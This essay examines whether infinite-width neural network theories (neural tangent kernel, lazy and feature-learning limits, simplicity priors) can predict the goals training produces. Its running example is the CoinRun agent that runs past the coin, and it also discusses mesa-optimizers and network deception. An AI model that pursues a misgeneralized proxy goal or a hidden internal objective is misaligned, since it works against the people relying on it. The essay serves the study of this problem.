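# What infinite-width theories of neural networks can and cannot say about the goals that training produces

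## The question and the idea of an infinitely wide network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, and training adjusts them step by step until the function does well on a set of examples. Nobody can solve the equations that describe training for the networks in commercial use, but since about 2018 mathematicians and physicists have solved them, or at least made them manageable, for idealized networks with infinitely wide layers. The resulting theories describe how fast such networks learn, what error they make on new data and, in some cases, the exact function they compute after training. AI safety researchers also want to know whether these theories help predict the goals a trained system will pursue in situations that its training did not contain.

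The standard illustration of the problem comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels full of monsters and other obstacles. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the only reward comes from collecting a single coin at the end of the level. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Then they moved the coin to a random reachable spot and ran the agent again. It still dodged the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the far end of the level.

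Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) replicated the experiment in *CoinRun*, training an agent on the same number of levels and steps and testing it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. Their baseline, a crude script that picks at random among three ways of moving right, got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 points is roughly what one might expect if the agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava but not to seek coins. The paper also presents a proprietary remedy from the company Aligned AI, which is a reason for some caution, but these two rates concern only the standard agent and the script.

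The cleanest check is probably the one in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), where making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward. The agent therefore collects coins only when it happens to bump into them.

Even "reach the end of the level" may not describe what the agent learned to pursue. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues made the end wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the same network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The same training run had produced two different stand-ins for the coin, with the agent choosing actions that fit "move right" and estimating value as if the goal were "be at the wall".

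The reward was correct, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right would have earned the same reward. A million more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished between them. Shah and colleagues make the general point that two settings of a network's constants can both do well on the training data and still differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance and on the system's inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a given design and training procedure to produce some solutions rather than others.

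More varied data can lead training to favor one goal over the other. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels (2, 3, 6 or 11%), the agent skipped it less often as that share rose. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. This is encouraging, but it requires already knowing which two goals to tell apart.

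The evidence so far suggests that the tie-break is more than noise, so there is something for a theory to predict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them pairs of objects in 276 combinations, most of them unlike anything in training. For each agent, they gave every object a single score. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, although nothing in the training had required the agents to be so consistent.

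### Defining a learned goal

The usual name for the CoinRun failure is goal misgeneralization: a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an objective other than the intended one, though both fitted the training data. Armstrong and colleagues write this compactly. Let $R$ be the true reward and $R'$ some other reward, and let $\pi^{R}$ and $\pi^{R'}$ be the policies (rules for choosing actions) that maximize each. An agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralizes if

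$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ in the new setting.}$$

Shah and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. When they flipped the picture upside down for an agent trained in a different game, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability and is not evidence about its goals.

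*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the original account never specifies formally how low the reward must fall. Experimenters can get around this by scoring the agent on the suspected wrong goal as well as the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does so for a maze in which a mouse should find cheese but may have learned to go to the corner. An agent that scores badly on cheese has misgeneralized if it scores well on corners, but has probably just broken down if it scores badly on both.

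A learned goal, in the behavioural sense used here, is the objective that best describes what a trained system does, including on inputs unlike its training data. Koch and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing one helps to predict its behaviour. This definition leaves open whether anything inside the system corresponds to the goal.

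A learned goal can also be defined internally, as an objective represented inside the network and used to choose its outputs. The main source for this definition is Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Training could in principle produce a network that does run a search, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, and its objective the mesa-objective. In a hypothetical example, an agent is trained in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might head for the doors or for the red objects. If it plans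 its route by search, its choice depends on which of the two its internal objective specifies.

A network can have a goal in one sense without having it in the other. "Move right" describes the CoinRun agent well, and a network could do this without planning. Koch and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, infer that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin. They trained a second program to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. Given the raw screen, this helper called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the activity of the agent's next-to-last layer, it called 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and it tended to call near ledges.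 These results fit the inference but are indirect evidence for it, because the helper may have failed to use information that was there.

### How a network trains

A neural network consists of layers of units. Its width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Before training, the weights are random numbers, and this starting point is called the random initialization.

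The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers it. For each weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slopes, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Reinforcement learning also makes gradient updates, but the agent's behaviour determines what data it sees.

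Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient in this procedure. The procedure is still hard to understand because it is so complex. A modern system may have hundreds of billions of weights, and how each one changes at a step depends on the current values of the others.

### What a limit theorem asserts

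Width helps for the same reason that a large poll is more predictable than a single voter. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, write the input to unit $i$ of a layer as

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}^{\ell+1}\,\varphi\big(h_j^{\ell}\big),$$

where $N$ is the width, the $W_{ij}^{\ell+1}$ are the weights and $\varphi$ is the fixed curve. At initialization this is a sum of many random terms. Without the factor $1/\sqrt{N}$ its typical size would grow with the width; with the factor, the central limit theorem keeps it steady. Any quantity that averages over all the units, such as how similarly a layer responds to two different inputs, then depends less and less on the particular random draw as $N$ grows. At infinite width the draw stops mattering, and a theorist can follow the population of units as a whole and forget about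 the individuals.

A limit theorem makes this precise for training. Suppose we fix the depth, the training data, the length of training, and a rule for how the initial weights and the learning rate change with width. Let $f_N(x)$ be the output of the trained network of width $N$ on input $x$. In a typical theorem, $f_N(x)$ approaches a fixed value $f_\infty(x)$ as $N$ grows. However small a margin of error we choose, a sufficiently wide network's output will almost certainly be within that margin of $f_\infty(x)$.

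Infinite-width results depend on what is held fixed as the width grows. A width that is ample for four layers and a thousand examples may be far too small for a hundred layers and a billion examples, and the theorem alone does not give the threshold. If depth or data grow along with the width, the limit itself can be different. The scaling rule matters just as much, so the same design has more than one infinite-width version, and these behave differently. Under one common rule, the hidden layers barely change during training, and a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel, describes everything the network learns. This is called the lazy limit. Mean-field and maximal-update scaling shrink the network's output further, and the hidden layers then change during training even at infinite width.

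Simon and colleagues compare infinite-width limits to the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and apply to ordinary containers of gas. The comparison is fair, and its weak points are also useful. A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules, and random fluctuations in an average over that many are smaller than one part in a hundred billion. By the same rule of thumb, an average over 10,000 units is accurate to about one per cent. The gas law also fails when a gas is close to condensing, because it assumes that molecules do not attract one another, and adding more gas does not correct that assumption. Similarly, making a network larger does not make a limit taken under the wrong scaling rule informative.

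Many theorists nevertheless assume that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones, and that making a network larger mainly reduces the error. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Suppose the hypothesis is true and some limit theorem describes the CoinRun agent almost perfectly. Whether we can learn anything about goals from the theorem still depends on what kind of guarantee it contains.

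Some theorems guarantee that training reaches low loss. The lazy limit has a particularly simple one, which *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an explanatory post from a 2022 programme for alignment researchers, sketches in a few lines. Let $e(t)$ be the list of the network's errors on the training examples at time $t$. With squared error as the loss and very small steps, the errors obey

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -H\,e(t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e(t) = \exp(-Ht)\,e(0),$$

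where $H$ is a table of similarities between the training examples. In an ordinary network $H$ shifts as the weights move, and the equation has no such tidy solution. In the lazy limit $H$ stays constant, and provided that it is positive definite, every error shrinks to zero. It is a striking result about a procedure that could, for all anyone knew, have got stuck. But it does not separate a coin-seeker from a right-runner, since both do equally well on the training levels.

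Simon and colleagues report that, for lazy networks, theory can go beyond the training data and accurately predict the average error on new examples from the same source. The CoinRun equivalent would be predicting the agent's score on new levels with the coin still at the end. The two goals earn the same reward on those levels too, so we could predict the score exactly and still not know which goal the agent had learned.

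A guarantee can also cover behaviour off-distribution, that is, on inputs of a kind that training did not contain. One example would be a proof that an agent trained in a given way will run past the coin at least nine times in ten on levels where the coin has been moved. Only this kind of guarantee bears directly on goals, because goals that fit the training data equally well differ only off-distribution. The other guarantees are still useful, since a system must be competent before its goal can misgeneralize.

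An off-distribution guarantee requires a theory that gives the network's output on unfamiliar inputs and a way to translate claims about goals into claims about those outputs. The lazy limit provides such a theory, at least in principle, because its formula applies to any input. The translation is fairly easy for claims about coins and walls, but much harder for the properties that most worry safety researchers. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* acknowledges this difficulty for the question of whether a network is deceptive.

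There are roughly four views on what infinite-width theory can contribute. The most hopeful is that the lazy limit already supplies a prior over functions, which ranks possible solutions before any data arrive, and that this ranking determines whether an agent learns to seek the coin or the right-hand wall. Others hold that only the feature-learning limits can be informative, because a network whose internal features never change is a poor model of one that has learned to represent coins, doors or people. More sceptical researchers think that finite width and depth change which solution training finds, so even the right infinite limit may give the wrong answer about a real network. And some think that goals lie outside these theories altogether, because a formula for a network's outputs doesn't describe what the system is trying to do, and because the choice of data and the order of the training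 stages may affect its goals more than anything the mathematics of width can capture.

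## The view that the lazy limit gives a prior over learned functions

The most hopeful view starts from how little each weight in a very wide network has to move. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and the output

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\varphi(w_i \cdot x).$$

Here $w_i$ are the weights from the input $x$ into unit $i$, $a_i$ is the weight from that unit to the output, and $\varphi$ is the same fixed function for every unit. All the weights start as independent random numbers of typical size one. The factor in front keeps the size of the initial output at about one, whatever the width.

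The slope of the output with respect to $a_i$ is $\varphi(w_i\cdot x)/\sqrt{n}$, and with respect to $w_i$ it is $a_i\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x)\,x/\sqrt{n}$. Both have size $1/\sqrt{n}$. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so over a training run each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A single weight therefore changes the output by only about $1/n$ (its movement times its slope). Gradient descent moves the weights in directions that make these changes add up instead of cancelling, so $n$ of them together change the output by an amount of order one. The network can therefore fit its data even though each weight moves very little.

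With $n = 10{,}000$, a weight moves by about 0.01 and contributes about 0.0001 to the output. A shift of 0.01 in $w_i$ alters the slopes by only about one per cent, so the slopes at the end of training are nearly those at the start. The resulting correction to the output is also about 0.01, and it vanishes as $n$ grows. In the limit the network behaves exactly like its linear approximation around the initial weights $\theta_0$:

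$$f(x,\theta) = f(x,\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is a straight-line function of the weights but usually not of the input, so a lazy network can still learn complicated curves.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for any fixed depth. With squared loss and a learning rate below a certain threshold, the gap between a network of width $n$ and its linear approximation stays on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ throughout training. The paper also reports how far the weights moved in networks with three hidden layers, trained for about 131,000 steps on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change in the weights fell like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the first and last layers and like $1/n$ in the middle layers.

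*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, pointed out that a large multiplier on the output also produces this regime. Suppose the output is $\alpha\,g(x,\theta)$, where $g$ starts near zero. To change the output by one, training has to change $g$ by only $1/\alpha$, so the weights need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far and the slopes hardly change. A multiplier of 100 can thus make a network of ordinary width lazy. Whether a network is near the lazy limit therefore depends partly on how engineers scale it, and not on its size alone.

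### From fixed slopes to kernel regression

If the slopes stay fixed, everything that matters about them for training fits into one function of two inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, define it as

$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p},$$

where the sum runs over all the weights. Two inputs are similar in this sense if changing the weights to raise the output at one also raises it at the other. For the network above, the formula becomes

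$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\varphi(w_i\cdot x)\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x') + a_i^2\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x)\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x')\,x\cdot x'\Big].$$

The first term comes from the output weights and the second from the input weights. The kernel is an average over units, so it settles to a fixed value as $n$ grows. Jacot and colleagues prove that this happens at any depth and that the limiting kernel stays constant during training. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the curve $\varphi$ and the spread of the initial weights, so one can compute it before seeing any training examples. In their experiments, the kernel of a network of width 500 visibly grew over 200 training steps, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed.

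With squared loss and very small steps, the output at any input $x$ follows

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = -\eta \sum_{i} \Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the training inputs and their correct outputs. Each remaining error pushes the output at $x$, and pushes it harder the more similar $x$ is to the example in question. At the training examples this is the equation for $e(t)$ given earlier, but it holds equally for inputs that training never contained. If we let training run to the end, the solution is

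$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,H^{-1}y \;+\; \Big[f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,H^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

Here $X$ is the list of training inputs, $y$ the list of correct outputs, $H$ the table of similarities among the training inputs, and $f_0$ the random function that the network computed before training. The first term is the prediction of kernel regression, an old statistical method. It is a weighted sum of the training outputs, and the factor $H^{-1}$ keeps near-duplicate examples from counting twice. The term in brackets is what remains of the initialization. It is zero at every training input but generally not elsewhere, so two runs that differ only in their random starting weights agree on the training data but can disagree on other inputs. This term averages to zero over many runs.

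Real networks can come close to this formula if they are designed to. Lee and colleagues trained a wide image-recognition network, with 1,024 channels per layer, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and its outputs closely followed those of its linear approximation. They used small learning rates, though, and found that the gap between the network and its approximation grew with the size of the dataset. More width can compensate, but the theory strictly applies to infinitely wide networks trained on a finite amount of data.

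### Eigenfunctions, learning order and test error

Kernel regression learns some patterns much faster than others. To see which, one looks for the kernel's eigenfunctions, the functions $\psi_k$ that satisfy

$$\int p(x')\,\Theta(x,x')\,\psi_k(x')\,dx' = \lambda_k\,\psi_k(x),$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the inputs come. An eigenfunction is a pattern across inputs that the kernel merely rescales, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the scaling factor. Any error the network makes on the data is a sum of such patterns, and each shrinks independently of the others, in proportion to $e^{-\lambda_k t}$ in suitable units of time.

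Suppose two patterns have eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and the network starts with an error of one in each. At time 1 the first error is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, and the second is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. The network has nearly finished learning the first pattern but has barely begun the second, which takes until time 100 to reach the same accuracy. Jacot and colleagues found similar gaps in real data. For 512 handwritten digits, the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern is almost constant across images, so a lazy network learns the overall average about forty times faster than it learns anything that distinguishes one digit from another.

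The eigenvalues also determine how much data each pattern requires. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive a formula for the average error on new examples. If the data contain no noise and the method fits them exactly, it reads

$$E = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_k c_k^2\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + P\lambda_k}\right)^2,$$

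where $P$ is the number of training examples and $c_k$ is the amount of pattern $k$ in the function to be learned. The numbers $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ follow from the eigenvalues and $P$:

$$\kappa = \sum_k \frac{\kappa\lambda_k}{\kappa+P\lambda_k}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_k \frac{P\lambda_k^2}{(\kappa+P\lambda_k)^2}.$$

We can read $\kappa$ as a moving threshold. When $P\lambda_k$ is nine times $\kappa$, the squared factor for pattern $k$ is one per cent. A pattern with $P\lambda_k$ far below $\kappa$ contributes nearly its whole weight to the error.

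The derivation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but its predictions are very good. For a two-layer tangent kernel, the formula reproduced the measured error curves for telling handwritten 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. According to the formula, the first task is easier because more of the 0-versus-1 distinction lay in the patterns with large eigenvalues. The eigenvalues themselves were similar for both tasks. A trained network with 50,000 hidden units also followed the curve until there were enough examples for its finite width to matter.

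For high-dimensional inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the same theory predicts that a lazy network needs roughly $D^k$ examples to learn a polynomial of degree $k$ in $D$ dimensions. With 25 dimensions, that is about 25 examples for a linear rule, 600 for a quadratic one and 16,000 for a cubic one. A lazy network therefore has a strong, quantifiable preference for some rules over others. But the error formula covers only new examples from the same source $p$, so its success is not evidence about the kernel's predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

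### The limit as an explicit prior

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* applies this theory to the choice between the coin and the end of the level. The training data leave that choice to the network's prior, and the lazy limit lets us write the prior down. Take any list of inputs, let $K$ be the table of their similarities under the tangent kernel, and let $z$ be a proposed list of outputs. The log probability of those outputs is

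$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,z^{\top}K^{-1}z + \text{const} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(u_k\cdot z)^2}{\lambda_k} + \text{const},$$

where $u_k$ and $\lambda_k$ are now the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $K$. A list of outputs is improbable to the extent that it relies on patterns with small eigenvalues.

For example, suppose two inputs each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.8 to each other. The eigenvectors of $K$ are "both outputs equal", with eigenvalue 1.8, and "outputs opposite", with eigenvalue 0.2. Suppose also that training fixes the first output at $+1$ and provides no information about the second. Then $z^{\top}K^{-1}z$ is about 1.1 if the second output is $+1$, and 10 if it is $-1$. The prior density is therefore higher at $+1$ than at $-1$ by a factor of $e^{4.4}$, or about 85. The most probable second output is 0.8, which is also what kernel regression predicts.

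The recipe for goals works in the same way. We would list the training levels together with some levels where the coin has moved, compute the kernel, write down the outputs of a coin-seeker and of a right-runner, and compare the probabilities of the two sets of outputs. We would not need to train a network or look inside one. We would not even need to think of the two candidate goals beforehand, because kernel regression gives the output on the altered levels directly, which would show what the agent would do. Few other proposals in this area offer a number that an experiment could contradict. The post raises the hope that the approach might one day support theorems that a given network is very unlikely to learn a tree-search algorithm. Such theorems would bear on learned goals in the internal sense, although the post acknowledges that abstract properties such as deception are hard to express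 in terms of eigenfunctions.

One objection is that the hidden features of a lazy network never change, whereas those of real networks do. One of the post's authors replies in the discussion below it that Bayesian inference multiplies a prior by a likelihood and contains no features, yet a prior that reproduced the way networks generalize would still be a useful theory of what they learn. This seems right, but the view's defenders still need to show that the tangent kernel is the right prior, or close to it.

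The prior can predict what lazy networks do on average, but it gives the wrong probabilities for how individual runs differ from that average. Jacot and colleagues show that the first term of the solution, the average over runs, is the most probable function given the data under a Gaussian prior with covariance $\Theta$. But Lee and colleagues prove that the spread of individual runs around this average does not match that of any Bayesian posterior, except when only the last layer trains.

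One of the post's co-authors also ran a small test, which went badly. They trained a three-layer network on five data points, noticed two odd bumps in the resulting curve, and checked whether the prior predicted them. At one bump the prior favored higher outputs, but it kept favoring them up to about 3, and the trained network had no such spike. At the other bump it favored outputs on the wrong side. The co-author suspected a mistake in the theory or the code. A mistake in the code seems plausible, because the most probable value under the prior should equal the kernel regression prediction, and a sufficiently wide network should end up near that prediction, apart from what remains of its initialization. Still, the recipe's proponents could not get it to work on five points, which is discouraging.

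### Random networks that happen to fit the data

A related line of work reaches a prior without assuming that the weights barely move. Imagine drawing all the weights of a network at random, checking whether it fits the training data, and throwing it away if it does not. Eventually some network will survive. This would be a hopelessly slow way to train anything, but it defines a clear probability for each function. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that a network with random weights computes $f$, and let $P(S)$ be the probability that it fits the training set $S$. For every function that fits,

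$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P_B(f_1\mid S)}{P_B(f_2\mid S)} = \frac{P(f_1)}{P(f_2)}.$$

The data cancel out of the ratio. If ordinary training behaved like this procedure, the odds between two goals that both fit the data would be the same as in an untrained network.

The suggestion that training behaves roughly like this goes back at least to *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), which compared the two procedures on small logical functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples at each step. For each combination of design and dataset, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each made no training errors,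 and recorded how each classified a fixed set of test items. They counted two networks as the same function if their answers matched on every test item. They then estimated $P_B$ for the same functions from the infinite-width theory of random networks.

The two probabilities agreed well across several network designs, variants of gradient descent, and datasets, including images of digits and clothing and a set of film reviews. This agreement is impressive because $P_B$ can vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that all fit the training data. Changing the batch size, learning rate or optimizer did shift the probabilities, but the paper treats these shifts as second-order effects.

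This prior differs slightly from the tangent-kernel one. In the formula for one hidden layer above, the covariance of a random network's outputs is only the first term, while the tangent kernel adds the second term for the learning done by the input weights. Lee and colleagues compared the two sets of predictions and found them similar but noticeably different. Anyone forecasting goals from "the infinite-width prior" therefore has to say which one they mean, since the two might give different forecasts in a close case.

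Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) give the latest form of the argument in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ such functions. After training on 64 of the inputs, about $2\times10^{19}$ functions still fit, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the rest. Networks do much better than chance when the target function is simple. The researchers measured a function's simplicity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and testing how far a standard compression method could shorten it.

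They then changed the prior, which gives better evidence than a correlation. In networks with tanh activations, a larger spread in the initial weights weakens the preference for simple functions. Networks with the weaker preference generalized significantly worse on simple targets, and both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, so a prior must fall about as fast as $2^{-K}$ to keep complex functions from taking most of the probability. Under the standard initialization, it fell at about this rate. Under the wider one, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than average, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. Multiplying the measured prior by a term for the fit to the data also gave a good approximation to the complexity of the functions that trained networks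 found.

Mingard and colleagues limit the claim themselves. They want to explain why large networks generalize at all, and they expect feature learning to matter for why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also think that recent progress in systems like GPT-4 probably owes much to biases from the optimizer rather than the initialization. The evidence is also limited for predicting goals, because the test items in the image experiments of 2020 and 2025 came from the same collections as the training items. The method could in principle classify networks by what they do on altered inputs, which would test the view directly, but these experiments did not do this.

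### Whether the prior favors simplicity

In the discussion under an online post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, the post's author points out that there is a mathematical proof that every function with a high probability under random weights is simple, but no proof that every simple function has a high probability. Summarizing all this as "networks learn the simplest goal that fits" conflates the two claims.

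The proof is short enough to sketch. Rank all the functions a network can compute by their probability under random weights. At most $1/p$ functions can have probability $p$ or more, so a function with probability $p$ stands at place $1/p$ or higher. We can therefore specify it by describing the network and giving its place in the ranking, which takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ binary digits. A function with a probability of one in a million needs only about 20. If $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$, then, apart from small corrections,

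$$P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c},$$

where the constant $c$ covers the description of the network. This is an upper bound. It prevents complicated functions from being probable and does nothing to lift simple ones.

The proof uses almost nothing specific to neural networks. It works for any mapping from weights to functions that has a short description, so even a system that could represent only straight lines would satisfy the bound. In practice, some simple functions seem to be hard for networks to learn. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* gives the example of the parity function, which reports whether a string contains an odd number of ones and takes one line of code. The sharper theorems also concern low entropy, a narrower property than simplicity. A function has low entropy if it gives the same answer on most inputs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*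 (2019) proves that, at infinite width, adding layers of a common type strengthens the bias towards such functions. Parity gives each answer on exactly half of the inputs, so it has the highest possible entropy.

The missing half matters because it is the half that makes simplicity priors attractive in theory. The model for such priors is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that the method's guarantee of eventually predicting well does not come from its preference for short programs as such. It comes from a property called universal dominance. For every rival predictor $\nu$ in a very broad class there is a constant $c_\nu > 0$ such that the method's own probability $\xi$ satisfies

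$$\xi(x) \ge c_\nu\,\nu(x) \quad\text{for every data sequence } x.$$

Every hypothesis in the class starts with enough weight for evidence to make it probable. Nobody has proved a similar lower bound for lazy networks. In the discussion of the two claims, another participant suggested calling the prior of lazy networks a "pseudosimplicity prior", under which some important classes of simple functions may get very little weight, and the post's author agreed.

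Simplicity is also relative to a language. The same 2026 paper notes that two universal machines can assign a given sequence probabilities that differ by any factor. "Go to the coin" and "go right" are both short in English, but their lengths in English don't indicate their probabilities in a network that receives a grid of pixels. The tangent kernel has the advantage of providing a definite, computable measure of simplicity, even if that measure does not match our intuitions.

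### How much data a complex rule needs

A simplicity prior and a weaker bias differ in how much data it takes for a complex rule to be preferred over a simple one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the best rule minimizes the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to encode what it fails to predict in the data. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe, a better rule takes 110, and the better rule saves a tenth of a bit per example. The better rule is then preferred after 1,000 examples, and a rule with twice the extra length and the same saving would need twice as many. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data as this account predicts. If both rules predict the training data perfectly, as in CoinRun, the saving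 is zero and no amount of data will cause a switch.

A lazy network may be far less efficient than this. Consider a simplified case in which only the last layer trains, so that the network combines a huge number $N$ of fixed random features. There are $d$ training examples with labels $+1$ or $-1$. A small fraction $p$ of the features happen to match every label, and the others are coin flips. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives each feature a weight proportional to its overlap with the labels. That overlap is $d$ for a perfect feature and typically about $\sqrt{d}$ for a random one. Each feature contributes its weight times its overlap to the final fit, so

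$$\frac{\text{contribution of perfect features}}{\text{contribution of random features}} = \frac{pN\,d^2}{(1-p)N\,d} = \frac{p\,d}{1-p}.$$

The perfect features dominate only if their frequency $p$ among the random features is greater than about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of training examples. If a feature that requires a circuit of complexity $C$ has frequency $2^{-C}$, the network needs about $2^C$ examples before the circuit outweighs the noise. A 20-bit circuit needs about a million examples, and a 40-bit circuit needs about a trillion. Solomonoff induction would need an amount of data roughly proportional to $C$.

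The calculation is crude because it treats features as either perfect or useless, assumes the link between complexity and frequency, and ignores the earlier layers. Jacot and colleagues stress that these layers contribute collectively to the tangent kernel even in the limit. A different initialization or an added penalty on the weights could also change the result. The result does not directly contradict the $2^{-K}$ law that Mingard and colleagues measured, since they scored the compressibility of 128 answers, not the rarity of a circuit. It is broadly consistent with the $D^k$ rule for polynomials, where the amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the complexity of the rule.

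If the argument is roughly right, a lazy agent would probably blend a very large number of weak cues, most of them meaningless individually, rather than settle on either the coin or the wall. Its behaviour on altered levels would depend on the balance among those cues. A circuit that represents an objective and searches for ways to achieve it would be even rarer, so the lazy prior would give almost no weight to learned goals in the internal sense. That would be reassuring about mesa-optimizers, but only for networks that cannot build circuits during training and must rely on those already present among their random units.

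## The view that only feature-learning limits are informative

Many researchers think that a network that cannot build circuits is the wrong thing to study. An agent that seeks coins must tell them from walls and monsters, and trained networks often contain hidden units that respond to particular kinds of object. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, a 2021 forum post by the user interstice, argues that a lazy network can never acquire such units. Interstice defends this claim in a long exchange with johnswentworth.

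In a lazy network of width $n$, the gradient for a hidden unit passes through the unit's weight to the next layer, which has an effective size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Training therefore changes the unit's activity by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$. These changes add up at the output, but each one vanishes as the width goes to infinity. In the limit, every hidden unit computes the same function after training as before, so a coin detector would have to exist at initialization.

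One commenter suggested that a large random network might already contain car detectors, because researchers had found that deleting some of the weights of an untrained network can leave a smaller network that performs as well as a trained one. Interstice replied that it matters how common these detectors are. If a trained network has 15,000 units and one of them detects cars, the density of car detectors is 1 in 15,000. At initialization it might be 1 in $2^{50}$, a number that interstice made up for illustration. By the rough calculation in the previous section, a lazy network would need about $10^{15}$ examples to distinguish such a rare feature from noise. The deletion results don't do much to answer this objection, because the number of ways to delete weights grows exponentially with the size of the network, and searching through them is itself a kind of training.

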